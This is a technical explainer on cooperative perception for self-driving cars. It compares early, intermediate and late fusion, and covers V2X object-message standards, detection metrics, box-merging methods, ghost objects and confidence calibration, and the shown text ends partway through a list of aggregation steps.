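# Late and intermediate fusion in cooperative perception for self-driving cars: what each loses, and why outputs made for different tasks cannot always be merged

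## How connected cars share what they perceive

In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units share sensing information so that each perceives more than its own sensors show. They share it over V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") radio, which links a vehicle to other vehicles, roadside units and other road users. The technique attracts interest because buildings and other vehicles block a single car's sensors, and distant objects return too little signal for the car to recognise them.

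Connected cars can share raw sensor data (early fusion), the internal features of a neural network (intermediate fusion), or finished results such as a list of detected objects (late fusion). The choice affects how much bandwidth a message needs, how much of the information in the original sensor data it preserves, and whether the receiving car can use it.

A self-driving car, the ego vehicle, is approaching a van in a row of vehicles parked along the right-hand kerb. Fifteen metres ahead, a pedestrian is stepping out between the van and the next parked car, and the van completely hides the pedestrian from the ego vehicle. Two other connected cars have a partial view. Car A is coming the other way, and its laser scanner reaches the pedestrian's head and shoulders over the back of a parked car. Car B is waiting in a side road opposite, where a tree hides half of the pedestrian's body. Papers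 on cooperative perception often describe such scenes. *V2VNet* (Wang, Manivasagam and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who chases a ball into the road from behind a parked car, and *Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues) shows a child running out from behind a food truck.

### One car's pipeline and its three exits

Car A's perception starts with its LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever its beams hit and produces a cloud of points. *F-Cooper* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2019) puts a typical frame at about 100,000 points and 4 MB. Only a few of those points lie on the pedestrian.

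The encoder, a neural network, turns the point cloud into features, which are lists of learned numbers that summarise what the sensor registered at each place. Many systems arrange these features in a bird's-eye-view (BEV) feature map, a top-down grid around the car. The encoder in V2VNet sorts the last five laser sweeps into a grid of cubes 15.6 cm wide. Its convolutional layers then reduce the grid's resolution fourfold in each direction, so each cell of the finished map covers about 62 cm of road, roughly the width of a person. Because the cell holds numbers rather than a label, it can retain weak evidence of a person before the system decides whether anyone is there.

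The decoder, the part of the network that converts the feature map into candidate objects, makes that decision. Each candidate is a bounding box (position, size and heading) with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The car discards candidates below a confidence threshold, removes duplicates, and passes the rest to its planning software. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the pedestrian scores 0.35 in Car A and 0.30 in Car B. Both cars drop the pedestrian from their output, although both had laser points on the pedestrian's body.

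*Collaborative Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists three points in this pipeline from which a car can share data: the network's input, its features and its output.

- Early fusion: the cars send point clouds or images. The ego vehicle adds the head and shoulders from Car A to the half-body from Car B and runs its own detector on the fuller figure.
- Intermediate fusion: the cars send feature maps. The ego vehicle's network can combine two weak traces of a person before any threshold applies.
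- Late fusion: the cars send what survived the threshold. In this scene neither message contains the pedestrian.

Some systems output an occupancy grid, in which each cell has a probability of being occupied, or a semantic map, in which each cell has a class such as road, lane or vehicle, rather than a list of boxes. Sharing a finished grid or map is also late fusion.

Late fusion came first. According to *OPV2V* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021), Rauch and colleagues proposed a module in 2012 that aligned shared boxes in space and time with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tracking method. Work on object sharing led to message standards from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and SAE, an engineering association, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues). In 2019 a group at the University of North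 Texas published both alternatives. In *Cooper*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019) merged raw point clouds from different positions, by their account the first study to do so for self-driving cars, and within months F-Cooper shared features instead. V2VNet (2020) then combined compressed feature maps from several vehicles using a graph neural network, which treats each car as a node and passes information between nodes.

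### Notation and the common frame

*STAMP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the following notation for this process. Car i records sensor data I_i, and its encoder E_i produces the feature map F_i = E_i(I_i). A fusion layer U_i combines F_i with the maps received from other senders into a single map F′, and the decoder D_i produces the output O_i = D_i(F′). If the car receives no messages, F′ is F_i. In practice, the sender also compresses its features and the receiver decompresses them.

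Car j's data is relative to its own position, so the receiver must convert the data to the receiver's coordinate frame. Chen and colleagues rotate and then shift each laser point p using T_ji(p) = Rp + d. The matrix R comes from the difference between the two cars' yaw, pitch and roll, and d is the offset between their positions.

Suppose Car A is 40 m ahead of the ego vehicle and 3 m to its left, facing it. Car A measures the pedestrian's position as 25 m ahead and 5.5 m to its left. Rotating (25, 5.5) by 180° to match the ego vehicle's heading gives (−25, −5.5), and adding Car A's offset (40, 3) gives (15, −2.5). The pedestrian is 15 m ahead of the ego vehicle and 2.5 m to its right, just beyond the van.

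| Fusion | Message from car j | What the ego vehicle i computes |
|---|---|---|
| Early | sensor data I_j | O_i = D_i(E_i(I_i ∪ T_ji(I_j))) |
| Intermediate | feature map F_j | O_i = D_i(U_i(F_i, T_ji(F_j))) |
| Late | finished result O_j | O_i merged with T_ji(O_j) |

Converting a feature map to the receiver's coordinate frame takes more work than converting points, because the rotated cells no longer line up with the receiver's grid. Wang and colleagues resample the map by interpolating between neighbouring cells. In OPV2V, senders instead convert their point clouds to the receiver's frame before encoding them. This avoids resampling, but a sender must know each receiver's pose in advance and encode its data separately for each one.

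All of these methods depend on each car's estimate of its own position and heading. Satellite positioning with correction signals is accurate to centimetres, and inertial sensors fill the gaps between satellite updates, but tunnels and streets between tall buildings block or reflect the signals (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks*, 2026).

### Measuring detection: IoU and AP

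Most comparisons of fusion methods use average precision (AP), which depends on intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of two boxes divided by the area or volume they cover together. If a car measures 4 m by 2 m from above, and the detected box is the same size but 0.5 m too far to one side, the two boxes share 4 × 1.5 = 6 m² and together cover 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 m², so the IoU is 0.6. This detection counts as correct under AP@0.5, but under AP@0.7 it counts as a false alarm and the car counts as missed.

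To compute AP, the detections are ranked by confidence. Each correct detection contributes the precision at its rank, which is the share of boxes down to that rank that are correct. AP is the sum of these precisions divided by the number of real objects. Suppose a street holds four real cars and the detector returns four boxes, which are, from most to least confident, a good one, the displaced one above, a false alarm and another good one. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the precisions are 1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the missed car adds nothing, so AP is 2.75/4, or 0.69. At 0.7, the displaced box no longer counts as correct, so the precisions are 1 and 2/4, and AP falls to 0.38. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth this calculation, and many quote AP as a percentage.

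The same position error reduces box overlap more for small objects than for large ones. If Car A misjudges its heading by 1°, the reported position of the pedestrian, about 26 m away, shifts by about 0.45 m, which reduces the IoU for a 0.6 m square pedestrian box to about 0.14. At longer range, a heading error also greatly reduces the overlap for cars. Wang and colleagues calculate that turning a 5 m by 2 m box by 1° around a point 70 m away reduces its IoU with the original to 0.39. The exact figure depends on which way the car faces, because a 1.2 m shift across the box removes more overlap than the same shift along it.

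### The datasets

Four public datasets supply much of the evidence on how early, intermediate and late fusion compare.

- OPV2V is simulated. Xu and colleagues generated its 11,464 frames in the driving simulator CARLA, with two to seven connected cars in each, and labelled only vehicles.
- DAIR-V2X comes from real roads in Beijing, where Yu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *DAIR-V2X*, paired an instrumented car with roadside sensors at 28 intersections and labelled ten classes, including pedestrians.
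- V2V4Real comes from Ohio: Xu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *V2V4Real*, drove two cars within 150 m of each other over 410 km of road, and their benchmark scores all vehicle types as one class.
- V2X-Real contains 33,000 LiDAR frames from two cars and two roadside units, with over 1.2 million boxes in ten categories, according to *V2X-Real* (2024).

V2X-Real is the dataset that best matches the hidden-pedestrian case. *DINO-CoDT* (2025) calls it the first multi-class benchmark for collaborative perception, with scores for vehicles, pedestrians and trucks. However, the review *Collective Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2024) says it was recorded at a single Los Angeles intersection and has limited variety. Results from OPV2V and V2V4Real cover only vehicles, so they apply to pedestrians only by analogy. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026)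 reviewed about 400 publications and found that evaluation in the wider field is still concentrated in simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests.

### Why a message with less information can work better

Each step of the pipeline works only on the output of the step before it and takes no new measurement of the street. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, covers every chain of this kind: processing a message cannot add information about the scene. If S is the scene and Info stands for mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), then

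Info(S; O_j) ≤ Info(S; F_j) ≤ Info(S; I_j).

A trained network adds general information about what people and cars look like, but this information is the same on every street and can't show whether someone is standing behind a particular van. An ideal receiver with an unlimited radio link would therefore never do worse with raw data than with features, or with features than with boxes, even when it adds its own sensor data.

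Real receivers do not follow that order. On simulated traffic, Wang and colleagues measured an AP@0.7 of 68.5 for a car on its own, 86.3 with shared boxes, 88.5 with shared point clouds and 89.9 with shared features. The features scored higher than the point clouds from which the encoder had computed them. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits what a receiver could extract from a message, because actual receivers fall short of that limit by different amounts.

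Part of the shortfall comes from the radio link. In the V2V4Real benchmark, a message averages 0.96 MB for raw data, 0.20 MB for compressed features and 0.003 MB for boxes. At about 25 megabits per second, the rate Wang and colleagues assume for a range of 120 m, raw data takes roughly 300 milliseconds to send, features 64 and boxes one. The LiDAR completes a sweep every 100 milliseconds, so raw data would fall further behind with each sweep. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 4 m in 300 milliseconds. Stronger compression or sending only part of the point cloud shortens the delay, and Cooper's case for sharing raw data over existing networks relied on sending selected regions.

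Sharing raw data also introduces noise. A laser sweep takes time, and two moving cars record the same moving object at slightly different moments, so their merged points can form a smeared or doubled shape. Wang and colleagues suggest this as one reason raw-data fusion lost accuracy on fast objects. In V2V4Real, Xu and colleagues report that sharing boxes worked better than sharing raw data for vehicles 30 to 50 m away, with an AP@0.7 of 22.2 against 20.8. A delay of 100 milliseconds widened the gap to 19.8 against 16.3. Over all distances combined, raw data did better, at 32.1 against 26.7 without the delay.

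How useful a message is also depends on how well the receiver can interpret it. In OPV2V, sharing features gave a higher AP@0.7 than sharing raw data in seven of eight comparisons, which covered four detectors on two test sets. Xu and colleagues credit the attention module that combines the feature maps. The raw-data versions had no such module and passed the pooled points to a standard detector, so the comparison partly measures the difference between two networks. In F-Cooper, Chen and colleagues assumed that all cooperating cars run the same detection model, because the numbers in a feature map have meaning only for a decoder that has learned to use them. An ego vehicle from another manufacturer may be unable to use Car A's feature map, but it can place a box given in metres on its own map without knowing how Car A computed it.

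## Sharing detected objects: how boxes are merged and what they leave out

Cars need a common message format to use each other's boxes, and standards bodies in Europe and the United States have each published one. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (TS 103 324, 2023) defines the Collective Perception Message (CPM), and SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (J3224, 2022) defines the American equivalent, the Sensor Data Sharing Message (SDSM).

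### What an object message contains

A CPM starts with the sender's temporary identifier, a reference time and a reference position. A short description of the sender follows, then (about once a second) a description of its sensors, and finally the objects. Each object has these entries:

| Entry | Status in the ETSI message |
|---|---|
| Identifier and time of measurement | required |
| Position | required; vertical coordinate optional |
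| Velocity, acceleration, orientation, turn rate | optional |
| Length, width, height | optional |
| Class, with a confidence level for each candidate class | optional |
| Perception quality, from 0 to 15 | optional |
| Age of the track, and which sensors detected the object | optional |

Each position, motion and orientation entry comes with a margin of error, which ETSI calls a confidence value. The sender estimates that the true value lies within this margin 95% of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, dividing the margin by 1.96 gives the standard deviation, so a margin of 0.5 m corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.26 m. A sender can also include the correlations between entries. The receiver then builds the covariance matrix Σ = SCS, where S is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations and C is the correlation matrix. The merging formulas below use Σ.

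The margin of error concerns where an object is. For whether it exists, the CPM has a coarser measure, the perception quality. With ETSI's default weights,

quality = ⌊(r_d + r_c + r_a) / 3⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The term r_c is a running average of the detector's confidence, scaled to 15 and rounded down. The term r_d is the same average for whether the sensor detected the object at all in each measurement, and r_a adds one point for every 100 milliseconds since the first detection, up to 15. A candidate that has scored 0.3 in every measurement for one second gets ⌊(15 + 4 + 10) / 3⌋ = 9. A candidate that the sensor has detected once, at 0.9, gets ⌊(15 + 13 + 0) / 3⌋, which is also 9. A receiver therefore cannot work back from the quality to the detector's score.

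The CPM can also describe free space. A sender can give the area each sensor covers and the confidence level for detecting objects and empty ground there. The receiver traces rays from the sensor past the corners of each reported object and treats the area behind the object as unknown. This simple model sometimes fails, for instance when a radar detects a second vehicle behind the first. In such cases, the sender can describe up to eight further regions, each with its own confidence level.

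The SDSM has similar core fields. According to *Intersection Safety via Infrastructure Sensor-Sharing* (2024), a report from 5GAA, an industry association that promotes cellular V2X, the message contains the type of device that sent it, the device's position, and each object's offset from that position. Speed and heading are always present, acceleration is optional, and separate fields give the accuracy of these values. Vehicles and vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, have additional fields.

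### Which objects a sender reports

A CPM sender selects objects to report every 100 milliseconds to one second. Under the rules that ETSI recommends for vehicles, the sender reports a pedestrian, cyclist or animal on first detection. Once any detected pedestrian, cyclist or animal has gone unreported for half a second, the next message should include all of them. The sender reports a car or motorcyclist on first detection, and again when it has moved more than 4 m, changed speed by more than 0.5 m/s or turned by at least 4° since the last report, or when a second has passed. Roadside units may use their own rules. A message can therefore omit an object that the sender still sees, and the receiver has to predict the object's position until the next report.

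An object must also have a perception quality above 3. With the default weights, this threshold excludes no new detection, because r_d starts at 15 and the quality is then at least 5. It mainly removes objects that the sensors have stopped detecting. The pedestrian behind the van is never checked against the threshold, because Car A's detector has already discarded the candidate.

In dense traffic, many cars repeatedly report the same objects. Todisco, Andreani and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*, describe an early 2026 draft revision of the ETSI standard that addresses this problem. Under the draft, senders prioritize objects with a high "value of information", which is much higher for a pedestrian who suddenly steps into the road than for a parked car. The available radio capacity determines how many objects a message lists.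 ETSI has not settled on a formula for the value. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and relevance*, evaluated two candidates and found that both ranked objects more accurately than the current rules.

Several of ETSI's optional formulas lower an object's value if other senders have already reported it. This saves radio capacity but withholds second observations that could confirm the first. ETSI suggests a limit of ten omissions in a row.

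### Deployment and trials

In September 2026, Todisco and colleagues described the deployment of cooperative systems in Europe as "still in its infancy". Carmakers have sold more than two million cars there with ITS-G5, a V2X radio derived from Wi-Fi, but the first generation of services covers a car's own position and movement, and events such as roadworks. Sharing detected objects belongs to the second generation. China has several pilot projects, and similar work is under way in South Korea and the United States.

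The American work concentrates on junctions. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has studied how the SDSM could alert a vehicle at a signalised junction to a pedestrian hidden from view. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) describes a roadside unit that sends each object's type, position, velocity and dimensions, so vehicles can plan for people outside their line of sight. SAE International's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025) covers uses from driver warnings to automated driving.

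The European standard is still changing. Neumann reported in *UPER bit incompatibility of different ANS.1 Compilers* (May 2024) that the industry did not yet consider the published version ready for production. That November, the standards body ETSI issued *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (2024), a procedure for checking whether different manufacturers' equipment works together. 5GAA points out that even with a common format, implementers choose the message interval, whether to apply the inclusion rules and how to assemble messages, and that nobody had investigated how different choices would work together.

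### The case for sharing objects

Mehr, Gohari and colleagues (2026) observe in *SimBEV2X* that late fusion, in which cars share detected objects, does not require large volumes of data or a particular perception model or type of sensor. A carmaker whose cars send boxes can therefore replace its detector without consulting its competitors. The receiving car may even have no perception system of its own, since a reported position is enough to warn a human driver.

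The messages are also small. Todisco and colleagues count 13 bytes for the basic description of an object and about 400 bytes for a typical message with 20 objects, including headers and the security data that lets the receiver authenticate the sender.

Each entry also has a physical meaning, so engineers can check a message field by field, which they can't do with a feature map. A receiver can compare a reported speed with the object's next reported position, and investigators can read the messages after a crash. ETSI adds that reports from enough independent senders may expose a corrupt or manipulated one.

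Object sharing extends what a car knows about its surroundings, at least in simulation. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, simulated a four-lane highway with 60 vehicles per kilometre. With 30% of vehicles connected, the ego vehicle was aware of more than 88% of vehicles at distances up to 300 m. With half connected, it was aware of more than 97%. These results assume accurate sensors and positioning. With noisy sensors, average awareness reached only about 80%, even at the highest share of connected vehicles. The simulation also counted a vehicle as found if its estimated position was within 5 m of its true position, which is reasonable for a car on a highway but far too loose for a pedestrian beside a van.

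### Merging the boxes step by step

Suppose Car A had scored the pedestrian at 0.7 and sent a box. The ego vehicle would then have to combine this box with its own detections.

**Transform.** A CPM gives an object's position in metres east and north of the sender's reference position, so the sender has already applied its own heading. If p is this offset, and q_j and q_i are the positions of the sender and the receiver, the object's position in the ego vehicle's frame is

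x = R(q_j + p − q_i),

where R rotates the east and north axes to match the ego vehicle's heading. For the pedestrian behind the van, this gives the same position as the earlier calculation, 15 m ahead of the ego vehicle and 2.5 m to its right.

The uncertainties add up as well. If the errors are independent, and leaving aside the ego vehicle's heading error,

Σ_x = R(Σ_p + Σ_j + Σ_i)Rᵀ,

where Σ_j and Σ_i describe the uncertainty in the two cars' own positions. If Car A locates the pedestrian relative to itself with a standard deviation of 0.26 m, and each car knows its own position to 0.5 m, the result has a standard deviation of about 0.75 m. Most of it comes from the cars' positions.

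**Compensate for time.** The message gives the time of each measurement. If Δt has passed since then, the receiver moves the object forward, usually at constant velocity v:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + vΔt, and Σ_x grows to Σ_x + Δt²Σ_v + Q.

Here Σ_v is the uncertainty in the velocity, and Q allows for changes in speed or direction. The formula leaves out any correlation between the position and velocity errors. In 200 milliseconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves 0.3 m and a car at 50 km/h moves 2.8 m. Velocity is optional in the CPM, so for some objects the receiver has to estimate it from successive messages.

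**Match.** The receiver then decides which boxes describe the same object. It can compare them by IoU or by distance. One common distance takes the uncertainties into account:

d² = (x_a − x_b)ᵀ(Σ_a + Σ_b)⁻¹(x_a − x_b).

A 1 m gap between two boxes is strong evidence that they are different objects if both positions are accurate to 10 cm, but weak evidence if both are uncertain by a metre. Mohammadisarab and colleagues match boxes by plain distance, using a greedy method that pairs the two closest boxes, then the next closest, and so on. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance.

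The two methods can disagree. Suppose the ego vehicle detects two pedestrians at 0 m and 2 m along a kerb, and a sender with a position error of more than a metre reports them at 1.1 m and 3.5 m. The greedy method first pairs the closest boxes, at 2 m and 1.1 m, which leaves 0 m to pair with 3.5 m, for a total distance of 4.4 m. The Hungarian algorithm correctly pairs 0 m with 1.1 m and 2 m with 3.5 m, for a total of 2.6 m. If the receiver does not pair boxes more than 2 m apart, the greedy method produces three pedestrians instead of two.

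**Remove duplicates or combine tracks.** The simplest way to finish is non-maximum suppression, which Xu and colleagues used for the late-fusion results in OPV2V. It handles matching and removal together:

1. Sort all boxes, the ego vehicle's and the senders', by confidence.
2. Keep the box with the highest score.
3. Delete every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold τ.
4. Repeat with the boxes that remain.

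Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring of several overlapping boxes and discards the rest. If two cars report overlapping boxes for the same pedestrian, with scores of 0.6 and 0.7, the result is the second car's box, still scored 0.7. The first car's observation changes neither the position nor the score.

A filter uses both observations. If their errors are independent, the standard formula weights each position by its precision, the inverse of its covariance:

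Σ⁻¹ = Σ_a⁻¹ + Σ_b⁻¹, and x = Σ(Σ_a⁻¹x_a + Σ_b⁻¹x_b).

Cars often cannot guarantee that their errors are independent. Mohammadisarab and colleagues therefore use covariance intersection, which remains valid when the correlation is unknown:

Σ⁻¹ = ωΣ_a⁻¹ + (1 − ω)Σ_b⁻¹, and x = Σ(ωΣ_a⁻¹x_a + (1 − ω)Σ_b⁻¹x_b).

The receiver picks the ω between 0 and 1 that makes the combined uncertainty smallest. Suppose one car locates a pedestrian to within 0.5 m along the road and 1 m across it, and a car in a side road does the reverse. The formula for independent errors gives an uncertainty of 0.45 m in both directions. Covariance intersection, with ω = 0.5, gives 0.63 m, which is less precise but does not count shared errors as separate evidence.

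These formulas improve the estimate of where an object is, but they don't raise the estimated probability that it exists. They also can't be applied to an object if no car has sent a box for it.

### What the boxes leave out

A box leaves out most of the detail about an object's shape that the sensor data contains. An open car door, a ladder projecting from a roof rack or a child's raised arm either becomes part of the box or falls outside it. ETSI also lets senders shorten a message by reporting several pedestrians as one group with a head count, which doesn't tell the receiver where each person is.

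A shared box also leaves out the object's surroundings. Car A's points on the head and shoulders are stronger evidence of a person when they appear above a gap between parked cars than above a hedge that has the same shape every day. Car A's network may have used this context to reach its score, but the receiver cannot examine it with its own network. Wan and colleagues note that late fusion carries over errors from earlier stages, including sensor noise and misclassification.

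Free space is hard to convey because the receiver calculates the hidden areas from the reported objects. A tree hides half of the pedestrian from Car B. Unless Car B reports the tree or the area it blocks, the receiver's ray tracing treats the ground behind the tree as visible. Suppose Car B gives a detection confidence of 90% for this area, and the receiver takes this to mean that Car B would have reported a real pedestrian nine times out of ten. If the probability of a pedestrian was 0.1 beforehand, the odds were 1 to 9. Assuming that Car B almost never reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the missing box multiplies those odds by about 0.1, and the probability falls to about 0.01. Car B's own estimate was 0.3, which is weak evidence for a pedestrian, but the receiver has treated the missing box as strong evidence against one.

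Leaving out optional fields can also make it unclear which areas a sensor could see. 5GAA recommends that roadside units omit the heights of objects, because its junction use cases do not need them. But a sensor on a pole can see over vehicles, and taller vehicles hide more of the ground behind them. If the sensor is H metres up, an object of height h at distance d hides a strip of length dh/(H − h). For a sensor 6 m up and a distance of 20 m, a van 2.5 m tall hides about 14 m of road and a car 1.5 m tall hides about 7 m. Without the height, the receiver cannot calculate how much of the road behind a vehicle the sensor could see.

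### Two cars with weak evidence

The reporting threshold can remove evidence of the hidden pedestrian. For simplicity, suppose the probability of a pedestrian at this spot is 0.1 before any car uses its sensors, and Car A and Car B each raise it to 0.3 from their own sensor data. With the threshold at 0.5, neither sends a box, and the ego vehicle has no evidence of its own.

Odds make the evidence easy to combine. A probability P corresponds to odds of P/(1 − P), so the prior odds are 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and each car's odds are 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. The strength of a car's evidence is the factor by which it changed the odds:

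(3/7) / (1/9) = 27/7 ≈ 3.86.

In other words, each car's sensor data was 3.86 times as likely with a pedestrian present as without one. If the two observations are independent, both when a pedestrian is there and when nobody is, the factors multiply:

(1/9) × (27/7) × (27/7) = 81/49 ≈ 1.65.

Odds of 1.65 correspond to a probability of about 0.62, so the pooled evidence passes the threshold that neither car reached alone. A third car with the same independent evidence would raise the probability to 0.86.

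The result depends on how correlated the two cars' evidence is. Let L be the factor by which Car B's evidence multiplies the odds once Car A's is known, so that the pooled odds are (3/7) × L. If the evidence is independent, L is 3.86. If Car B's observation only repeats Car A's, L is 1 and the probability stays at 0.3. The pooled probability reaches 0.5 only if L is at least 7/3, or about 2.33. L would be lower if the cars ran the same detector, since both could mistake a signpost for a person, or if a message from Car A had already influenced Car B's score.

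The dependence can also work the other way. A head and shoulders in one view and half a body in the other may fit together as one person of plausible height. A false alarm would rarely produce such a match, so L could exceed 3.86. A receiver can't determine whether it does from the two scores alone, because they don't include what each car's sensors captured.

The calculation also depends heavily on the prior. If both cars reach 0.3 from a prior of 0.01, each must have had strong evidence for the object, and the pooled probability is 0.95. If the prior was 0.3, neither car's evidence changed the probability, and the pooled result is also 0.3. A detector's score does not include the prior behind it. The score may also not be a true probability, since a score of 0.3 need not mean that 30% of such candidates are real.

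### Sending low-confidence boxes as well

Senders could lower the threshold and share weak candidates too. In the example, this recovers the pedestrian if the receiver pools the scores. Non-maximum suppression would keep one of the two boxes and leave its score at 0.3, so a receiver with a threshold of 0.5 would discard it. The receiver also has to recognise that the two boxes describe one person, although one comes from a head and shoulders and the other from half a body. The CPM's perception quality cannot replace the score because it combines the detector's confidence with the age of the track. The class confidence could carry a low value, but it measures confidence in the object's type, assuming that the object exists.

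A single low-confidence box can be useful, because the right threshold depends on what the receiver intends to do. If c is the harm from slowing down needlessly and h is the harm from failing to slow for a real pedestrian, slowing down is worthwhile whenever the probability that the pedestrian is real exceeds c/(c + h). If h is four times c, this threshold is 0.2, so one box with a probability of 0.3 justifies slowing down. Car A chose its threshold of 0.5 for its own driving, on a different path through the street.

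Sharing low-scoring candidates adds false alarms. Suppose a car has 20 confident objects and another 60 candidates with scores between 0.1 and 0.5, averaging 0.2. If the scores are accurate probabilities, 48 of the 60 are not real. Pooling removes many of these because independent false alarms seldom fall in the same place, but some remain. When two cars both give an object a score of 0.3, as in the example, the pooled probability is 0.62, so 38 out of 100 such pairs are false.

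The extra boxes also take up radio capacity. At 13 bytes each, the 60 weak candidates increase the message from about 400 bytes to nearly 1,200. ETSI warns that a heavily loaded channel can lose messages, so sending boxes for doubtful objects may cause the receiver to miss reports of objects detected with high confidence. Todisco and colleagues review methods for limiting channel load, some of which drop low-confidence objects.

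A more selective approach is to rank candidates by how much they would change what the receiver knows. ETSI suggests relative entropy as one formula for the value of information. It measures the difference between a receiver's beliefs before and after a message. If the belief is the probability that an object exists, a report that raises it from 0.1 to 0.3 for a hidden pedestrian is worth about 0.22 bits, while one that raises it from 0.99 to 0.999 for a plainly visible parked car is worth about 0.01 bits. By this measure, the sender should report the pedestrian first. To use it, a sender has to estimate what the receiver already knows, and its detector has to pass weak candidates on to the ranking instead of deleting them.

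## Errors the receiver cannot correct

A message can also contain errors. A box may describe an object that doesn't exist, have an inflated score, repeat evidence the receiver has already counted, or give the wrong class or size. The sensor data that could explain the mistake stays in the sender's car. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *VeriFuse* that fixed geometric rules for merging boxes cannot determine why two sources disagree.

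### Ghost objects

A ghost object appears in the receiver's merged list but does not exist on the road. A detector can produce one by mistaking a signpost for a person. Merging can also produce one from correct detections. If two reports of the same car are too far apart to match, the receiver lists two cars.

Mohammadisarab and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Fusion or Confusion?*, the highway simulation that also showed how much object sharing adds to a car's awareness. They ran more than 1,000 simulations of ten seconds each on a 5 km road, and varied the share of connected vehicles from 0 to 100%. Every vehicle had five sensors with a range of 200 m, and connected vehicles reported everything they detected every 100 milliseconds. The simulations combined two kinds of error:

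- Sensing noise: at a distance of 100 m, the standard deviation of a measured position was either 0.1 m or about 5 m.
- Error in the sender's own satellite position: the standard deviation was either 0.5 m or 2 m.

A merged object counted as a ghost if it matched no real vehicle or lay more than 5 m from the vehicle assigned to it. Ghosts appeared even when both errors were set to their smaller values, mostly close to the ego vehicle and never beyond the range of its own sensors. Raising the position error to 2 m produced many more ghosts but reduced the share of real vehicles found by only about 2%. With high sensing noise, the number of ghosts also grew considerably as more cars were connected.

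*How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, measured this effect in simulated traffic with half the vehicles connected. It counted merged objects in each 50 m band of distance from the ego vehicle. A position error of 2 m added about one object per band, and high sensing noise added about four. If the simulated density of 60 vehicles per kilometre covers all four lanes, each band holds only about six real vehicles, including those ahead and behind.

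The ghosts in the most accurate condition come from the matching rule. A sender normally lists each object once, so the receiver never puts two reports from one sender in the same group. Suppose two cars drive close together, the ego vehicle detects both, and a sender reports the first as A and the second as B. If the receiver first pairs A with its own detection of the second car, B cannot join that group. If B is too far from the first car to match it, the receiver lists three cars. The "accurate" data in this study still had small errors. In the companion study, low sensing noise with no position error left the number of objects close to the error-free count.

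The receiver can't tell a ghost of this kind from a useful report. An unmatched box may be a misplaced duplicate, or it may mark a real object that only the sender can see, and finding such objects is the reason for sharing boxes.

Better matching removes some ghosts. Lin and colleagues match boxes from a car and a roadside unit by minimising a cost that includes motion:

cost = 0.45 (1 − IoU) + 0.35 min(d / 3 m, 1) + 0.20 min(d′ / 4 m, 1).

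Here d is the distance between the two boxes, and d′ is the distance between the positions predicted from each object's earlier movement. If two cars are side by side but moving at different speeds, d′ soon grows, even if one report is slightly misplaced. The highway simulations merged each set of messages without using this history, so a receiver that tracks objects over time might produce fewer ghosts than appeared in those simulations.

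### Confidence scores from different detectors

Suppose the ego vehicle places a box correctly on a parked car, with a score of 0.7. A sender reports the same car 0.5 m too far to one side, with a score of 0.9. For a car 4 m long and 2 m wide, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.6. If the suppression threshold is below 0.6, non-maximum suppression keeps the sender's box and deletes the ego vehicle's. Under AP@0.7, the remaining box counts as a false alarm and the car as missed, although the ego vehicle had detected it correctly.

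On DAIR-V2X, which was recorded on real roads, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*CoSDH*, 2025) found that merging boxes raised AP@0.5 from 66.5 to 67.9 compared with a car on its own, but lowered AP@0.7 from 55.5 to 50.5. They attribute the loss to low-quality boxes from senders, some of which override the ego vehicle's better ones. On the simulated OPV2V data, merging boxes raised AP@0.7 from 67.2 to 87.2.

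Scores from different detectors are not directly comparable. If a detector is well calibrated, 90% of its boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct, but many neural networks are poorly calibrated. In *Model-Agnostic Multi-Agent Perception Framework*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that PointPillars, a common LiDAR detector, was right much more often than its scores implied. If a receiver merges boxes from such a detector with those from a less accurate but over-confident one, non-maximum suppression deletes the better boxes. The receiver cannot detect this from the messages, because a score of 0.9 looks the same whichever detector produced it.

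Their remedy has two parts. First, each manufacturer runs its detector on a labelled public dataset and fits a calibrator, a function that converts the detector's score s into

c(s) = 1 − (1 − sᵃ)ᵇ.

The positive values a and b are fitted so that the converted scores agree as closely as possible with the labels. The function maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 and never decreases, so it preserves the order of a detector's own boxes and changes only how they rank against other detectors' boxes. If the fit for the over-confident sender gives a = 2 and b = 0.6, its score of 0.9 becomes 0.63. If the fit for the ego vehicle gives a = 1 and b = 1.5, its score of 0.7 becomes 0.84, so the ego vehicle's box is kept. The sender transmits only the converted score, so the manufacturer does not have to reveal its model.

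The second part, promote-suppress aggregation, replaces non-maximum suppression. For each group of overlapping boxes, the receiver

1. gives each box a new score, the sum of all scores in the group weighted by their IoU with that box (a box's IoU with itself is 1);
2. applies a softmax, which converts the new scores into shares that add up to 1 and exaggerates the differences between them;
3. keeps any box whose share exceeds 0.5.

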